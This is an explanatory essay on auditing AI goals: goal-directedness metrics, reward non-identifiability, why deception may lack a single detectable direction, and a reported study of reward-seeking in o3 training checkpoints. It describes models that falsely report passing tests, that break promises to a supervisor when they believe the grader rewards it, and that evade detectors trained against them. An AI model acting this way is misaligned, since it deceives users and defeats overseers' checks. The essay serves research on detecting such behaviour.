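*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a goal predicts its actions. Suppose a mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes the mouse wants cheese gives that move a probability of 0.8, for an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19, compared with 0.69 for a mouse that always goes to the cheese.

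When nobody knows the goal, the method can search over all goals that depend on a chosen set of variables. Researchers then only have to guess the variables rather than the exact goal, but the score may still be misleadingly low if the system is pursuing something outside that set. Including every variable doesn't help, because any system that acts predictably is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply the method to goals defined over a network's hidden states.

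Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. A player who wants to win a tennis match may act identically to one who wants to win it by a certain margin, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that tests of internal states also struggle to separate a goal from a more detailed version of it. An auditor who finds a variable for approval would likewise have to decide whether the model wants approval in general or only from automated tests. More experiments could settle that question, but finer distinctions will always remain untested.

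### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from the behaviour of a system that maximizes it. A reward function assigns a number to each thing that can happen. A central difficulty, identified by Ng and Russell (2000) in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Mario Martin points out in a university lecture that, in their setting, even a reward of zero for everything fits the behaviour, because no action is then better than any other.

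Other alternatives are less trivial. Suppose a robot goes from a starting point through a doorway to a charger, where the task ends. It gets 10 for reaching the charger and nothing for anything else, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ = 0.9. Now give each place a number Φ, with 0 at the charger, and define

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next place) − Φ(current place).

Let Φ be 10 at the doorway and 0 elsewhere. Moving to the doorway now gives a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, moving from there to the charger gives 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, and turning back at the doorway gives −10. The trip to the charger is worth 9 under both reward functions, because the original reward of 10 arrives one step late and is discounted to 9. Along any route, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(start), which the robot cannot affect, so the best behaviour is the same. But someone reading the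 new reward function would probably conclude that the robot's goal is to reach the doorway, not the charger.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly how much different kinds of evidence leave open, assuming unlimited data and a known environment:

| What the researcher knows | Which reward functions still fit |
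|---|---|
| All the best actions in every situation | Any with the same best actions |
| How often the system takes each action, if it favours better ones by a known rule | Those that differ by a change like the one in the robot example, or by moving reward between possible results of an action without changing its average |
| The expected total reward from each action | Those that differ only by moving reward between possible results of an action |

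Inferring a goal from behavior is also harder when the system may make mistakes. A mouse that always reaches the cheese might want it and choose well, or want to avoid it and always choose wrongly. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both explanations the same score. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem.

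### How far activations narrow the choice

The last row of the table suggests how access to a network's internals could help. The robot behaves identically under the old and new rewards, but the value of moving from the doorway to the charger is 10 under one and 0 under the other. If the network computes these values, a researcher who can read them can tell the two rewards apart.

The network may not compute such values, though, and even if it does, the researcher would have to recover them fairly exactly. Identifiability theorems often allow a one-to-one distortion, which could be enough to make the calculated reward wrong. If a method returned the cube of each value, the ranking of the actions would be right, but the reward calculated from the values would generally be wrong.

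The remaining uncertainty can also matter in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. The reward could be 1 for both, or 100 for the first and −98 for the second. Both average 1. If the first outcome always follows in deployment, the action is worth 1 under one reward and 100 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the effects of actions change, the inferred reward may be essentially unconstrained. Their proof assumes that the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself. To rule out such surprises, an auditor would need to know how the model values each outcome, including those that never occurred during the audit.

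### Conditions for discovery

For a discovery method to reveal an unanticipated goal, five conditions have to hold:

- The network represents the goal, or something that controls it, as a variable.
- The variable is active on the data that researchers examine.
- The method can separate it from other variables.
- The network uses it to produce behaviour.
- Someone who reads the result recognizes what it is.

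The first condition can fail even when it is reasonable to describe the model as having a goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the view that a model can believe something if attributing the belief helps to explain its behaviour, whether or not the model explicitly represents it. Similarly, a model could have a goal made up of habits without explicitly representing that goal.

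The second condition is easy to underestimate. Suppose a variable is active on 1 prompt in 100,000. The probability that an audit of 10,000 random prompts activates it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5%.

The audit would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of activating the variable at least once, and someone would still have to notice the one or few prompts that did. A deployed model that received 100 million similar prompts a day would activate the variable about 1,000 times a day. If auditors could choose prompts that activated it 1 time in 1,000, 10,000 prompts would almost certainly be enough, but choosing them requires some idea of what to look for. Unsupervised steering can avoid this problem, as it did when it brought out planted backdoors without their triggers.

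Two variables are hard to separate when they normally change together. During training, graders usually reward what users and developers want, so a single variable could represent both what is rewarded and what people want. Concepts that an auditor treats as separate may also be less distinct in the model. OpenAI reports that models sometimes use "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably when they reason about oversight.

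Testing whether a network uses a variable can give a false negative. When Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped their 122 heads from reading the task, the model still completed most tasks. Its performance dropped sharply only when they did the same to 250 heads. An auditor who tested only the smaller set might have concluded that those heads didn't matter, when in fact other heads had compensated for them.

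Whether auditors recognize what a variable represents depends on the concepts they already have in mind. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that people who focus on reward-seeking models may overlook similar motivations that are at least as plausible. An auditor who finds a variable for one of these motivations might label it "reward" because that concept is familiar.

### Why deception may have no variable of its own

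OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as a model pretending to be aligned while secretly following another agenda. This definition describes a relation among what the model represents as true, what it says and what it is trying to achieve.

Suppose a coding model finds that a test failed but tells the user it passed, in order to win approval. Its activations may contain variables for the failed test, the claim of success and the goal of winning approval. All three also occur in honest work, since models often find failed tests, report passed ones and aim for approval by doing good work. An auditor who looked at a list of active features might therefore find nothing unusual.

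Let *b* be 1 if the model represents the test as passed and 0 if not, and let *s* be 1 if its output states that the test passed and 0 if it states that the test failed. The output is dishonest when it contradicts what the model represents, so that (*b*, *s*) is (0, 1) or (1, 0), and honest when the pair is (0, 0) or (1, 1). The two dishonest pairs add up to (1, 1), as do the two honest ones, so any weighted sum of *b* and *s* has the same average over the dishonest cases as over the honest ones. No such sum can be high in both dishonest cases and low in both honest ones. A single direction could therefore detect dishonesty in general only if the network also computed whether *b* and *s* differ, which it doesn't need to do to produce a dishonest output. An auditor could use *s* − *b* to detect only dishonest claims of success, but would have to know which two variables to subtract.

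Knowing that a model's statement conflicts with its beliefs is still not enough to identify deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that a change of context easily alters a model's apparent beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model may therefore make a false statement because it is playing a character.

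A model can also deceive without saying anything false. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which develops probes for statements a model believes to be false, explicitly leaves out misleading truths and deceptive intent. To cover misleading truths, a definition has to include the listener. In the model of deception in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), the listener updates a belief about each possible state of the world in proportion to

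(how likely the speaker would be to say this in that state) × (previous belief in that state).

Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that the tests passed, and the assistant writes only "I ran the tests", which is true. The user expects such a brief report 90% of the time after a pass and 10% of the time after a failure, so their confidence in a pass rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. If the tests failed, the assistant has misled the user with a true statement, and only the user holds a false belief. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), as its title suggests, argues for separate detectors for different kinds of deception.

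### Traces that a deceptive plan would leave

Planned deception should arguably be easier to find. A model that chooses its words to mislead a particular reader has to predict what that reader knows, will check and will conclude. It needs representations of these things, and discovery methods can look for them. NLAs have already found unspoken references to graders in Claude models. Højmark and colleagues also cite a result from Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, in which steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is evidence that the model was using the representation.

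However, honest models represent their readers too, just as a good tutor has to know what a student misunderstands. An auditor who finds a variable that represents the reader knows where to look, but still has to test how the model uses it. For example, the auditor could change the variable so that the model represents a careful reader as one who checks nothing, and see whether its claims become less accurate. This approach would be less useful for deception that a model has learned as a habit, such as ending every report with a claim that all tests passed, because the habit requires no representation of a reader.

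Any of these detectors can become unreliable if developers train a model against it, since the model may learn to avoid detection without changing the behaviour.

### Reward-seeking in a training run of o3

Work by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI is evidence that an aim nobody planned can grow during training. They studied four checkpoints (saved snapshots of the model) from a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI used to improve o3's capabilities, without safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was reward-seeking, meaning that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

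A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs so that the two conflicted. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, which described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They used fine-tuning because the model might disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt or recognize it as a test. The documents described what the grader rewarded and what the leaders wanted, but not how any model behaved, so the copies had no described behaviour to imitate.

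They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed. The share of attempts in which it broke the promise was:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A similar change appeared on a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

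They also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented EU law grew during training. When two of the other parties conflicted, the preference between them changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, the preferences between the other parties should have grown too.

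The method mostly worked on models with known aims. The researchers trained three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leaders, and the method usually identified the right party. The exception was the copy trained to please users, whose choices slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. Redwood Research had trained another version with rewards that led it to cheat on unit tests. In that version, the average shift towards the grader on one coding preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

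The test resembles Kenton and colleagues' criterion because it changes what the model believes an action will lead to and checks whether the model adapts. It does not show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

### Which methods would have found it unprompted

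The researchers' method could not have discovered reward-seeking without a prior guess, because they had to name the grader as one of the competing parties. They had good reason to suspect reward-seeking because, in earlier work, they had seen many models write about how to pass coding tests and get a high score. Someone reading the model's reasoning could therefore have found the idea without looking at activations. This would not work for a model that acted on the same aim without mentioning it.

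Højmark and colleagues measured only behaviour in these experiments, so we can only estimate how well discovery methods would have worked on the o3 checkpoints. Comparing the early and late checkpoints seems promising because both come from the same run. The early one already responded somewhat to the grader, so ranking features by how much they strengthened would probably work better than looking for features found only in the late one. But a long training run changes many skills at once, so features related to the grader could rank low.

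An NLA would probably have the best chance of producing the word "grader" without the researcher asking about it. The researcher would still need something like the contrastive test to find out whether the model would side with the grader against its developers.

Causal differentiating concepts would have more trouble with ordinary data, because what the grader rewards there is usually what the developer wants. Unsupervised steering could make the model break its promise, especially since the prompt makes honesty compete with task completion. But many directions might do that, including ones for impatience or carelessness, and a researcher who saw only the broken promise would not know that the model usually broke it because of the grader.
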